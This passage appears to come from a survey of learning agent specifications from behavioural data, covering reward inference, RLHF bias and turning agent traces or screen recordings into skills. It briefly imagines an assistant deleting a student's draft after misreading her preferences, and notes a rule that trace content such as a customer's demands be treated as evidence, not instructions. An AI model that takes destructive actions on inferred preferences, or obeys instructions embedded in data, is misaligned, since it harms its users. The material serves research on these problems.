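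| Staff | β | Δ | βΔ | Predicted rate of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, and care little about approval | 10 | 0.244 | 2.44 | 92% |
| In between | 1 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 92% |
| Careless, and care a lot about approval | 0.1 | 24.4 | 2.44 | 92% |

Doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged, so the scale of a reward function is arbitrary until something fixes it. In the refund desk's reward function, the 1 point for a correct refund fixes the scale. If a supervisor is available and asking doesn't reduce the reward, Δ then equals *c*, the penalty for a missing approval. When the supervisor is out, the agent pays the refund anyway if *c* is below 1. An agent built on the careful reading (*c* = 0.244) would therefore pay without approval, while one built on the careless reading (*c* = 24.4) would leave the case open, even though both agents come from the same log.

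More varied data could settle this. Suppose the log also contained refunds that came up while the supervisor was out, and clerks left 60% of them open. Leaving a case open earns 0 and paying earns 1 − *c*, so β(*c* − 1) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Combined with β*c* ≈ 2.44, this gives β ≈ 2.0 and *c* ≈ 1.2. These estimates assume that β is the same in both situations, so they are wrong if clerks choose less consistently when no supervisor is around.

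Staff made a phone call in all 40 cases, and ln(40/0) is infinite, so a larger value for calling always fits the data better. Only the prior keeps the estimate finite, so the company's final estimate depends heavily on what the engineer assumed.

### Comparisons and corrections

People can also show what they value by judging finished work. Suppose a supervisor reads the records of two cases, *A* and *B*, and picks the one that staff handled better. Under the *Bradley–Terry model*,

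P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))))

where *r* is the reward of a whole run. With β = 1, the supervisor picks the better case 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. This is the two-option formula again, with the reward of a run in place of *Q*. Developers use it to train language models from people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

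Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, noticed that the same formula covers many other kinds of behaviour. They treat each piece of evidence as a choice *c* from a set of options *C*, and use a *grounding function* ψ to translate every option into a run that the reward function can score:

P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β*r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β*r*(ψ(*c*′)))

The sum runs over all the options in *C*. To apply this to the refund desk, an engineer has to fill in the last two columns of the table below.

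| Evidence | At the refund desk | Options *C* | Run that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A clerk handles a case from start to finish | Every way of handling it | The recorded run |
| Comparison | A supervisor prefers one of two finished cases | The two cases | The preferred case |
| Correction | A clerk stops the agent's draft refund and changes the card | Every change the clerk could have made | The agent's run with that change carried through |

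Every row produces a likelihood for the same reward, so a program can multiply them. Some rows are more informative than others. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal, the robot learns that going over the rug is bad but nothing about the goal. A demonstration also rules out rewards under which reaching the goal is bad, because the person walked there when they could have gone somewhere else.

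They also derive the exponential form. If we assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best reward by some average amount, the exponential form is the most random (maximum entropy) distribution that fits. This makes the formula a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

The set of options deserves as much care as β. In a comparison, everyone can see the two options, but in a demonstration the engineer has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. For example, all 900 payments in the log were made on weekdays. If *C* includes "pay on Saturday", this implies that staff strongly dislike paying at weekends. If *C* contains only the days when the office was open, every reward predicts weekday payments with certainty, so the log contains no evidence about Saturdays. The second version of *C* is right,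 but the engineer needs to know the opening hours to choose it.

### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data, assuming that people behave exactly as modelled. They did this by finding every change to a reward that would leave the data the same.

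One such change is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of every step. Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, as long as it gives zero to states where the run is over. Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting state. For example, the refund desk's reward could add about 5 points for obtaining an approval and subtract 5 points when staff move on to payment. This changes nobody's best action, so the log stays the same. But anyone reading this reward as a specification would conclude that the company values approvals for their own sake.

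Two rewards can also produce the same behaviour when actions have uncertain results. Suppose that after a phone call, 99% of refunds to a different card go to the real customer and 1% go to a fraudster. One reward gives 1 point for refunding the customer and −50 for refunding a fraudster, while another gives 0.49 for either result. Both average 0.49 (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 for the first), so staff who maximise the average behave identically under either. If fraudsters then discover that the new agent is easy to fool and their share rises to 10%, the average under the first reward falls to −4.1, but under the second it stays at 0.49, so an agent using the second reward keeps issuing the refunds.

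Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the possible results of taking an action in a given state have different probabilities in the new environment, the old data don't constrain the average reward for that action there. Their proof requires rewards that depend on the result of an action as well as on the action. Such rewards seem natural for a company that cares whether its money reaches the right person.

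None of this is a problem if the agent works in exactly the environment that produced the data and only needs an optimal policy there. Most of the data sources studied are good enough for that.

Kinds of data also differ in how much ambiguity they leave about the reward. Demonstrations by a noisily rational person rule out neither of these changes. Comparisons between whole runs still allow some potential shaping. Comparisons between arbitrary pieces of runs determine the reward of every step that can occur, if people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A supervisor who makes such errors is more informative than one who never does, because the error rate reveals how much better one case is than the other, as in the 73% and 95% above, and not only which is better. But few companies will show a supervisor the same two cases often enough to measure an error rate, and real errors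 may not follow the model.

### Goals and irrationality

So far we have taken the model of how people choose as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is the person's reward and the *planner* *p* turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the resulting policy *p*(*R*).

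Any reward fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. The refund log therefore fits all of these descriptions:

- Staff have no goals, and get approvals out of habit.
- Staff are perfectly rational, and what they value is doing exactly what the log contains, with all eight omissions.
- Staff want to avoid approvals, but they are perfectly anti-rational and do whatever serves their goals worst.

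Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, so more data can't help. They also adapt an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever it does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes the agent's shortfall at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these silly descriptions, although it usually makes learning possible despite such results. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Applying *p* to *R* produces the policy, so no pair that explains the policy can be much shorter than the policy itself. Each silly pair is close to this minimum length because it consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. A realistic pair has to contain more. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people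 will pay for goods, and the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of each such effect, and the policy alone doesn't settle which effects count as errors.

The argument has two weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, so the argument needs a notion of a "reasonable" language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal support, that the realistic pair is more complex. But part of the result holds without the conjecture. If (*p*, *R*) fits the behaviour, so does (−*p*, −*R*), and adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what people want from its exact opposite.

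People still guess each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, that they didn't get from observation alone. An engineer at the refund company would take for granted that the clerks aren't trying to lose its money. The researchers connect their result to Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The same distinction separates Jackson's optative statements from his indicative ones. In practice, someone has to supply the assumptions, and replies to the result differ mainly in who supplies them and how.

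### Assuming a particular kind of error

An engineer who knows how people go wrong can build the error into the model of how a person plans. Researchers have done this for short-sightedness, false beliefs, attitudes to risk and several other failings. An error can sometimes even make rewards easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can move towards one of two rewards, at the risk of falling into a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are, and so reveals nothing about them, while an optimist heads for the larger reward and so reveals which one it is.

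A program that assumes the wrong kind of human error can infer the wrong preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that assumes the student has a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on this inference could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

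*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises two theoretical results on how much damage a slightly wrong model of the person can do. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that the noisy-choice model leads to the right policies, given enough data, only if people take the best action more often than any other. If clerks make the wrong decision in 60% of cases of some kind, the inferred reward favours the wrong decision, and more cases only increase the program's confidence in it. Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. These are worst-case results and give little indication of how often such errors occur.

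Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested a repair on language models. They took two collections of questions designed to trigger reasoning errors, one with 205 questions and the other with 30,000, and turned each question into a choice between a sound answer and a biased one. They then labelled the biased answer as the preferred one three times out of four. A standard method assumes one β for every comparison, so it learns to prefer the biased answers. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate the probability *D* that bias had influenced each choice, and set

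β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(θ − *D*)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and *k* sets how steeply it falls.

This can overturn a majority. For example, if 75 of 100 comparisons favour the biased answer and β = 1 throughout, the best-fitting reward puts the sound answer 1.1 points below the biased one. If the judge detects the bias almost perfectly, so that β is 0.02 for the 75 biased choices and 0.98 for the other 25, the best-fitting reward puts the sound answer about 3.5 points above the biased one.

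In the experiments, the adjusted models chose biased answers significantly less often than models trained without the adjustment, and they performed no worse on unrelated tasks. The method worked with a frontier model as the judge on the small collection and with Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, on the large one. However, the researchers created the biased labels themselves, so the test doesn't show how well the judge would handle the mixture of bias, haste and honest disagreement in real people's choices. For each type of bias, the researchers also had to check the judge's scores against 20 annotated examples and reverse them where they ran in the wrong direction. Those annotations are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, as are the judge's criteria for what counts as biased.

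### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a particular kind of error by having a neural network learn the demonstrator's planner. They simulated six demonstrators on maps of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares. One demonstrator was optimal. The others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or tempted by nearby rewards, and only one of the two tempted demonstrators foresaw the temptation. Each of the six also had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse actions at random. The program inferred a reward function from each demonstrator's behaviour, and the researchers measured the true reward an agent would collect by planning with it, as a percentage of the maximum.

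Averaging their results separately for the steady and the noisy demonstrators gives this picture:

| Method | Six steady demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal person, network planner | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assume a noisily rational person, network planner | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
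| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Assume an optimal person, exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the demonstrator's errors beat both fixed assumptions on average. Assuming an optimal demonstrator recovered only 7% of the reward when the demonstrator was actually noisy and overconfident. Shah and colleagues still judged their findings mixed, because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner reached 98.1% and the learned one 86.9%. They say this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the errors, but in their table that holds only for the steady demonstrators and not for the noisy ones, which real clerks surely resemble more.

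Both learning methods rely on the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe. One needs 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, and the other starts by assuming that people are close to optimal. When that starting assumption was removed and everything was trained together, the agent collected 2.6% of the maximum reward.

Schwarzer and colleagues drop the planner. They train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour. The network scores close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, which shows that the loss from approximate planning was not inherent in learning about people's errors. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task, and pointing at the goal would also work. They also prove that, with enough data, no method can do better on average, provided that new behaviour comes from the same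 distribution as the training examples.

At the refund desk, the known rewards would be hard to obtain. The company would have to either set its clerks practice cases with stated goals and hope that they behave the same way at work, or go through old cases and ask what the clerks had been trying to achieve, which is already eliciting a specification.

### Planning for the rewards that remain

If the data leave many rewards possible, an agent can consider all of them instead of picking one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit all the evidence the *feasible set*. For each possible decision, they find the reward in this set under which the decision would do worst, then choose the decision whose worst case is least bad. Developers can also use the size of that worst case to judge whether they have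 enough evidence to go ahead.

In one example, a simulated person, Alice, values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The program has to estimate how much she prefers one way of driving down a road over another, given six pieces of evidence (demonstrations and comparisons). The true answer is 0.39. Rewards in the feasible set give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the program returns the midpoint, 0.20, and reports that it may be off by up to 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward from the set, as most methods do, could give an error of up to 1.64. The range includes zero, so the six pieces of evidence were not enough to determine which way of driving Alice prefers, which a single best-fitting reward would not show.

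The same reasoning applies to the refund agent when no supervisor is available. If *c* could be anything from 0.244 to 24.4, paying without approval could leave the company 23.4 points worse off than the best decision would, and waiting could leave it at most 0.76 points worse off, so the agent should wait. But the range for *c* assumes that β lies between 0.1 and 10, and nothing in the log supports either limit.

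## Turning agent logs and screen recordings into written instructions

A manager with a refund log and a chatbot is more likely to paste in the cases and ask for instructions that an agent can follow than to compute a probability distribution over the value of *c*. The LLM can also use facts that are missing from the log, for example that offices close at weekends and that fraudsters often try to redirect payments. So it may well drop the weekday rule and keep the phone calls, which no choice of minimum support and confidence could do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the LLM supplies the normative assumptions, but these come from its training, and the company's managers may not share them.

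### From traces to a skill

A skill's main file opens with a name and a short description, which the agent sees before deciding whether to load the rest. To write a skill from traces, an LLM needs the traces as text (messages, tool calls and results) and instructions on what to look for.

Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, give the LLM up to 50 traces at once. They ask it how the agent found the right records, which policies the agent had to check, in what order it used its tools, what showed that the task was finished, and what the agent did when information was missing. The LLM must treat everything in the traces as evidence, not instructions, because otherwise a customer's "you must refund me today" might become a rule. Along with the skill, the LLM lists its findings, with the traces that support each one and any that contradict it.

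Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Workflow-to-Skill* that turning traces into written instructions, or skills, is different from summarising them. A summary keeps what is prominent, but a skill also needs starting conditions, branches, checks and ways to recover from failure, which may take up very little of a trace. Traces also contain accidental steps and can omit rare operations that matter for safety. Their method therefore has the LLM first fill in a form with separate fields for the order of the steps, the decision rules at each step, and the tools and constraints. The LLM then writes the instructions.

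On 70 existing skills, this made the rebuilt skills reproduce the originals' behaviour 10.5% more consistently than simpler prompting did. However, Zhang and colleagues collected ten traces for every path through a skill, so a rare branch had as many examples as a common one. Real logs contain far fewer examples of rare branches.

### Learning from successes and failures

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu et al., 2026) divides the work among many copies of one LLM. In the main experiment, an agent with a starting skill attempts 200 spreadsheet tasks, and an automatic check marks each result right or wrong.

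A separate analyst then reads each trace and proposes an edit to the skill. If the run succeeded, the analyst reads it once and picks out behaviour worth repeating. If it failed, the analyst can open the spreadsheet the agent produced, compare it with the correct answer, and test a fix. If the analyst cannot establish why a run failed, that run contributes no edit to the skill.

In the last stage, the LLM merges the edits in batches of up to 32, then merges the results until a single edit is left. It resolves conflicts and favours edits that recur, because a change proposed independently from many traces probably reflects the task and not one odd case. In one run, 55% of the 323 proposed edits called for recalculating formulas after writing them and checking that they had worked. Another 16% aimed to protect the workbook's structure, for example by deleting rows from the bottom up so that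 the remaining row numbers stay valid.

Favouring recurring edits is like setting a minimum support, and at the refund desk it would make the phone calls less likely to be kept, because they occur in only 4% of cases. Trace2Skill reduces this problem by moving rarer observations into reference files that the agent can open when needed, though this helps only if the agent recognises when it needs them.

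Ni and colleagues tested the skills on two Qwen3.5 models, with 122 billion and 35 billion parameters. The table shows percentage pass rates on 200 new spreadsheet tasks and on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables that was not used to write the skills. The last column averages these scores and three others, weighting spreadsheet editing and table questions equally.

| Skill | Larger model, spreadsheets | Larger model, table questions | Smaller model, spreadsheets | Smaller model, table questions | Overall average |
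|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 21.5 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 18.2 |
| Human-written | 48.3 | 74.7 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 26.9 |
| Drafted from the larger model's own knowledge | 26.2 | 23.7 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 19.2 |
| Human-written, improved from the larger model's traces | 69.8 | 79.2 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 36.6 |
| Human-written, improved from the smaller model's traces | 55.0 | 77.3 | 29.7 | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| Model's draft, improved from the larger model's traces | 40.2 | 56.1 | 35.7 | 49.8 | 37.9 |
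| Model's draft, improved from the smaller model's traces | 34.5 | 54.6 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 32.5 |

The human-written skill, Anthropic's official one for spreadsheets, raised the larger model's pass rate on spreadsheet tasks by 21 points but roughly halved the smaller model's. So a company can't judge a written specification without testing it on the agent that will use it. The draft from the model's own knowledge made little difference on spreadsheets, which suggests that an LLM reading a log can't rely on its prior knowledge alone.

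Adding traces helped in all four cases. Improving the human-written skill with the smaller model's traces gave the best overall average, but with the larger model's traces, the weak draft finished slightly ahead of the human-written skill. The individual figures are much noisier than the overall averages. For instance, traces added 21.5 points to the human-written skill for the larger model on spreadsheets, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points across three repetitions.

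Edits can also cause failures outside the cases they came from. When the researchers added edits one at a time, one step fixed 57 failing tasks but broke 21 passing ones, and another fixed 26 but broke 46. Most of the newly broken tasks were unrelated to the problem the edit was meant to solve.

The most worrying result for the refund company is that analysts of failed runs generally did worse when they had only the log, which is all a chatbot would have if the company pasted its refund log into one. Ni and colleagues compared these log-only analysts with analysts that could also open files and see correct answers. The log-only analysts produced worse skills on average in three of four settings, twice by about 8 points and once by about 4, and the two were nearly equal in the fourth. The researchers found strong agreement on the cause in only four of 33 failures that both kinds of analyst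 had examined. When the log contained a parsing error, the log-only analyst attributed the failure to it 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the analyst that could check. In one case, the log-only analyst listed three nonexistent causes of failure for a run whose output was correct.

### What outcome labels add

Trace2Skill labels runs by automatically checking them against a known answer. In ordinary use, there may be nobody to judge which runs went well, partly because privacy and compliance rules can prevent a company from inspecting its users' traces at scale. Kang and colleagues measured what is lost without these labels.

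The experiments used two benchmarks. ThinkingBox-Bench has 516 support tasks from an online bank's IT desk, a consulting firm's helpdesk, a car insurer, a shop and a hotel, of which 514 were run. A run passes only if the records end up exactly as expected. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, law and management consulting. The agent produces work such as a financial analysis or a legal memo, and a grader checks it against hidden criteria.

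The agent, running on GPT-5.4, first attempted each task ten times without a skill. The researchers then gave the skill-writing LLM one of three kinds of evidence:

- **Successes only:** five successful runs of each selected task, all from tasks that the agent got right at least eight times.
- **Labelled mixture:** three successful and two failed runs of each selected task, all from tasks that the agent got right three to seven times, with a label on every run.
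- **Unlabelled mixture:** the same runs in the same order, without labels.

The LLM wrote either a *workflow* or an *ontology* from each kind of evidence, which makes six conditions. A workflow is an ordered list of steps. An ontology describes the things involved, their possible states and the rules that govern them, without putting steps in order. The agent attempted every task five times in each condition, always with skills written from other tasks. The table gives the change in pass rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

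| Skill and evidence | ThinkingBox-Bench (48.9% without a skill) | APEX-Agents (26.6% without a skill) |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow, successes only | +2.4 [0.2, 4.5] | +1.1 [−0.3, 2.5] |
| Workflow, labelled mixture | +3.8 [1.5, 6.1] | +0.4 [−1.0, 1.8] |
| Workflow, unlabelled mixture | +1.0 [−1.2, 3.1] | +0.4 [−0.8, 1.6] |
| Ontology, successes only | −0.5 [−2.6, 1.5] | +1.6 [0.2, 3.0] |
| Ontology, labelled mixture | +2.9 [0.6, 5.2] | +1.5 [0.1, 3.0] |
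| Ontology, unlabelled mixture | −0.4 [−2.4, 1.5] | +0.9 [−0.6, 2.4] |

These gains are small. On ThinkingBox-Bench, the labelled mixture did best for both kinds of skill, and most of the benefit disappeared when the labels were removed. Averaged over workflows and ontologies, labels added 3.1 points [1.4, 4.7]. On APEX-Agents they added 0.3 points [−0.8, 1.4], which is consistent with no effect. None of the gains on APEX-Agents is statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons.

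The comparison between labelled and unlabelled runs is more trustworthy than the gains over no skill, because it compares two kinds of skill and doesn't involve the old runs. Most of the no-skill runs were older, and the provider may have changed the model since. In a pilot with 24 consulting tasks, old runs without a skill passed 33.8% of the time and new ones 25.8%, a difference larger than any gain in the table.

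The LLM was told to contrast successes with failures when it had labels, and not to guess which steps had led to success when it didn't. The 3.1-point difference therefore reflects both the labels and the change in instructions. Without labels, an LLM that was free to guess might have recovered part of the difference, since a trace that ends with an angry customer is a fairly strong hint of failure.

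A missing label can lead to a bad rule. In one task, a caller reported a stolen phone without giving an employee number. Under the unlabelled skill, the agent had to stop if it had no identifier, so it failed all five attempts. With the labelled skill, it passed all five. Labels can also lend support to a false rule. In a car insurance task, the labelled skill required a signed form before the agent could add an excluded driver to a policy, a rule the LLM had generalised from a case in another state. The agent failed all five attempts with this skill but passed four of five with the unlabelled one. Kang and colleagues selected these cases after seeing the results, so the cases illustrate possible mechanisms but don't show how common each one is.

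Even the unlabelled mixture benefited indirectly from labels, because the researchers had used outcomes to choose the tasks and runs. They therefore added a test with randomly chosen runs and no labels, which is closest to the refund company's position. This test showed no clear gain in any of the five ThinkingBox-Bench domains. On APEX-Agents it showed two clear gains, of 4.5 points for workflows in management consulting and 2.5 points for ontologies in law.

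A pass rate is also an indirect measure of a specification. In every condition, most failures happened after the agent opened the skill intended for the task. Some of those skills were wrong, but others described the right steps and the agent didn't follow them.

### Learning from people's screens

A company can also record a person who already knows the job. *Work2Skill* (2026) uses 350 demonstrations of people doing tasks on a computer, about eight and a half hours in total. The recorder lines up the screen video with mouse and keyboard events and, where available, with the names and roles of buttons and fields, so a click at certain coordinates can be recorded as a click on "Submit". The researchers discarded recordings that missed key operations or ended in the wrong state, so every remaining demonstration is in effect labelled a success.

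An LLM agent then writes the skill from the recording. It looks at selected images and stretches of video as questions arise, and can return to the recording while writing. It must replace details of the particular case with general descriptions. If the recording leaves something uncertain, it must either include a check for the agent using the skill to make or state the limitation.

The researchers tested the skills on the demonstrated tasks, 64 from MyPCBench (personal office and everyday tasks) and 286 from OSWorld-Verified (general computer use). They also changed each of the 64 MyPCBench tasks, for example by altering the destination, date and seat preference in a flight booking, and tested the same skills on the changed versions. The table shows the average score out of 100, without and with a skill.

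| Model | MyPCBench, as demonstrated | MyPCBench, changed | OSWorld-Verified, as demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 → 85.3 | 73.5 → 81.8 | 74.5 → 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 → 86.2 | 83.3 → 87.2 | 79.2 → 82.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 38.4 → 44.6 | 42.9 → 51.6 | 32.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 → 34.1 | 27.8 → 36.3 | 27.5 → 33.4 |

The changed tasks are the better test, because we would expect agents to improve on a task after someone has shown them how to do it. Most of the gain remained when the tasks were changed. Each model fully solved between four and six more of the 64 changed tasks with a skill than without, which is encouraging but not many tasks. Each change stayed within the same application, so we can't tell from these results how an agent would cope with a different kind of case.

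The results also depended on which model wrote the skills and on the evidence behind them. All the MyPCBench skills came from the same recordings, but those written by Qwen3.5-9B raised GPT-5.5's score by only 1.1 points, while GPT-5.5's own raised it by 10.5. Leaving out the still images, the descriptions of buttons and fields, or the key logs lowered GPT-5.5's score by 5 to 11 points.

In one task, the agent had to book a restaurant for ten people, deal with three fallback restaurants before confirming, and save two favourites. With guidance that two earlier methods produced from the same recording, the agent scored 55 because it made the main booking but left the rest incomplete. It scored 100 with the Work2Skill guidance, which told it to recheck fields that might reset as it moved between pages and to deal with the fallbacks before confirming.

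### Recording products and narration

Two companies sell versions of this idea. OpenAI released Record & Replay for its Codex app on 18 June 2026, according to *Record and Replay* (2026), a blog article. Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported the launch of Anthropic's Record a skill on 21 July. Anthropic already had a recorder for browser tasks, which its *Release notes* (2026) list under December 2025.

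With Record & Replay, a Mac user performs a task while Codex observes the actions and the contents of the windows. Codex then drafts a skill that covers when to use the workflow, which inputs it needs, which steps to follow, and how to verify the result. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* describes the skill as inspectable and editable. OpenAI's help page, *Record & Replay*, advises users to state their goal and the inputs that may vary before they start, and to add any "hidden preferences that matter" afterwards, such as naming conventions and decision points. This advice is sensible, and it implies that a recording doesn't contain everything the agent needs.

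The "Record a skill" feature captures up to about ten minutes of the user's screen, clicks and typing, as well as speech if the user leaves the microphone on. Claude then proposes a new skill or changes to an existing one, and the user can read the text before saving or dismissing it. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* recommends talking while recording, because users can explain "why you skip a step or how you choose between two options".

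Narration could show why the refund staff phone customers before using a different card. While picking up the phone, a clerk might say "I'm calling because anyone could have sent this email" or "I'm calling because we can't take card numbers by email". The clerk is explaining the step without being asked, so the resulting skill is partly elicited. Not all narration is this useful. One user replying to OpenAI's announcement complained that people often just say where they are clicking.

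Review is especially important with these products because a user may record a task only once, whereas Trace2Skill can compare many runs to find out which steps recur. If a clerk demonstrates one refund with a supervisor at the next desk, the recording doesn't distinguish required steps from incidental ones or show what to do when the supervisor is out. The user has to notice these gaps while reading the draft. Anthropic keeps screenshots from the session but not the video or audio, so a colleague who later doubts a rule can see what the clerk did but can't listen to the explanation.

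### Principles from preferences

Sometimes the available record consists of judgments about finished work, like a supervisor's choices between pairs of cases. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a reward, which is hard to read. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turn them into a short list of written principles. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. The inverse method starts from the judgments:

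1. An LLM looks at each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "prefer the more concise answer".
2. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. An LLM applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the program counts how often it favours the answer that the person chose, favours the other one, or doesn't apply.
4. The principles with the best record form the "constitution".

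To test a constitution, the researchers gave it to an LLM and measured how often the LLM reproduced the original choices. They used artificial data with known principles as well as real preferences, including those of individual users and demographic groups. LLMs already share many common preferences, so they can do well on ordinary data without a constitution. The researchers therefore also reversed every choice in a dataset. The extracted principles helped the LLM reproduce reversed choices that it would not have made by itself, which means that the principles captured information from the data.

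However, different constitutions can reproduce the same choices about equally well, just as different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If the supervisor tends to prefer cases in which the clerk both phoned the customer and wrote long notes, "prefer cases with a phone call" and "prefer cases with long notes" may match the supervisor's choices equally well. The second principle might reflect the supervisor's bias or an accident of the sample.

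Later work measures many traits in a dataset instead of compressing it into a few principles. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to label which answer in each pair shows more of a given trait, such as confidence or friendliness, and calculates how strongly people's choices follow that trait. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues used a neural network to find the traits without a predefined list. They found that Reddit users favoured informality and jokes, while raters in two other datasets marked both down.

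## How flaws in behavioural data enter the specification

A rule miner, reward learner or skill-writing LLM can work as designed and still produce a bad specification, because it learns from records of imperfect work. Flaws enter the specification in at least five ways, and a remedy for one often does not fix the others.

### Common mistakes become rules

Specification miners that infer rules from common behaviour will turn a common mistake into a rule or miss the rule that the mistake breaks, as happened with the X11 time stamps.

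Le Goues and Weimer (2009), in *Specification Mining With Few False Positives*, blame miners for trusting all code equally. They compare mining to learning English grammar from school essays, where it makes sense to rely on the essays that passed. Their miner looks for rules of the form "after calling *a*, a program must call *b*", in three steps:

1. It estimates how trustworthy each piece of code is. The signs include how recently and how often programmers changed it, how much of the project its last author contributed, whether someone copied it from elsewhere, how readable it is, and how often it is likely to run.
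2. It combines these estimates along each path through the program.
3. It scores each candidate rule on the estimates together with the usual counts, such as how often *b* follows *a*, and reports the rules that pass a cutoff.

The researchers set the weights by linear regression on rules that people had already judged valid or false. They compared two versions against an earlier miner on seven Java programs with about 866,000 lines of code.

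| Miner | Valid rules | False rules | Share false | Violations found with the valid rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier miner, no quality weights | 68 | 567 | 89% | 426 |
| Weighted, balancing precision and recall | 49 | 107 | 69% | 740 |
| Weighted, precision only | 20 | 1 | 5% | 265 |

Someone has to read every candidate rule, so cutting the list from 635 to 156 or 21 saves a lot of work. The shorter lists also leave out valid rules, and the strictest version reports fewer than a third as many valid rules as the earlier miner. That may be fine for finding bugs, but a company writing a specification for an agent that pays out money should worry about the missing rules.

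Throwing out bad traces helped less than using the quality signs to score the rules themselves. When the researchers gave the earlier miner only the most trustworthy quarter of the traces, false rules fell from 683 to 306, but valid rules also fell from 75 to 39, so the share of false rules barely changed.

The refund company could try something similar. Suppose six of the eight unapproved refunds happened during a sale week, when staff paid 20 of the 100 large refunds. If an engineer counts each sale-week case as a quarter of a case, the confidence of the approval rule rises from 92% to about 96%, enough to pass a minimum of 0.95. The weighting helps only because the mistakes cluster where the engineer expected them. If staff had skipped approvals at the same rate all year, the confidence would stay at 92%.

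It's also easy to pick the wrong signs of quality. The best predictor in the Java programs was how often a path is likely to run, while the last author's share of the project had no detectable effect. So the company shouldn't assume that senior clerks' cases deserve more weight. Frequency probably works in software because programmers test the common paths and notice when they fail. In an office, a shortcut can stay common for years because nobody checks it, and weighting by frequency would then give that shortcut more influence on the specification.

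### Circumstances pass for requirements

The 900 weekday payments contain no mistakes. Staff paid on weekdays because the office was open then, but a learner that sees only the payments may infer that the day of the week was their reason for paying.

In machine learning, *causal confusion* means that a learner relies on something that accompanies the right action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that learns to copy the driver from images of the windscreen and dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But when the network drives the car, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so it never gets the signal it relies on to start braking.

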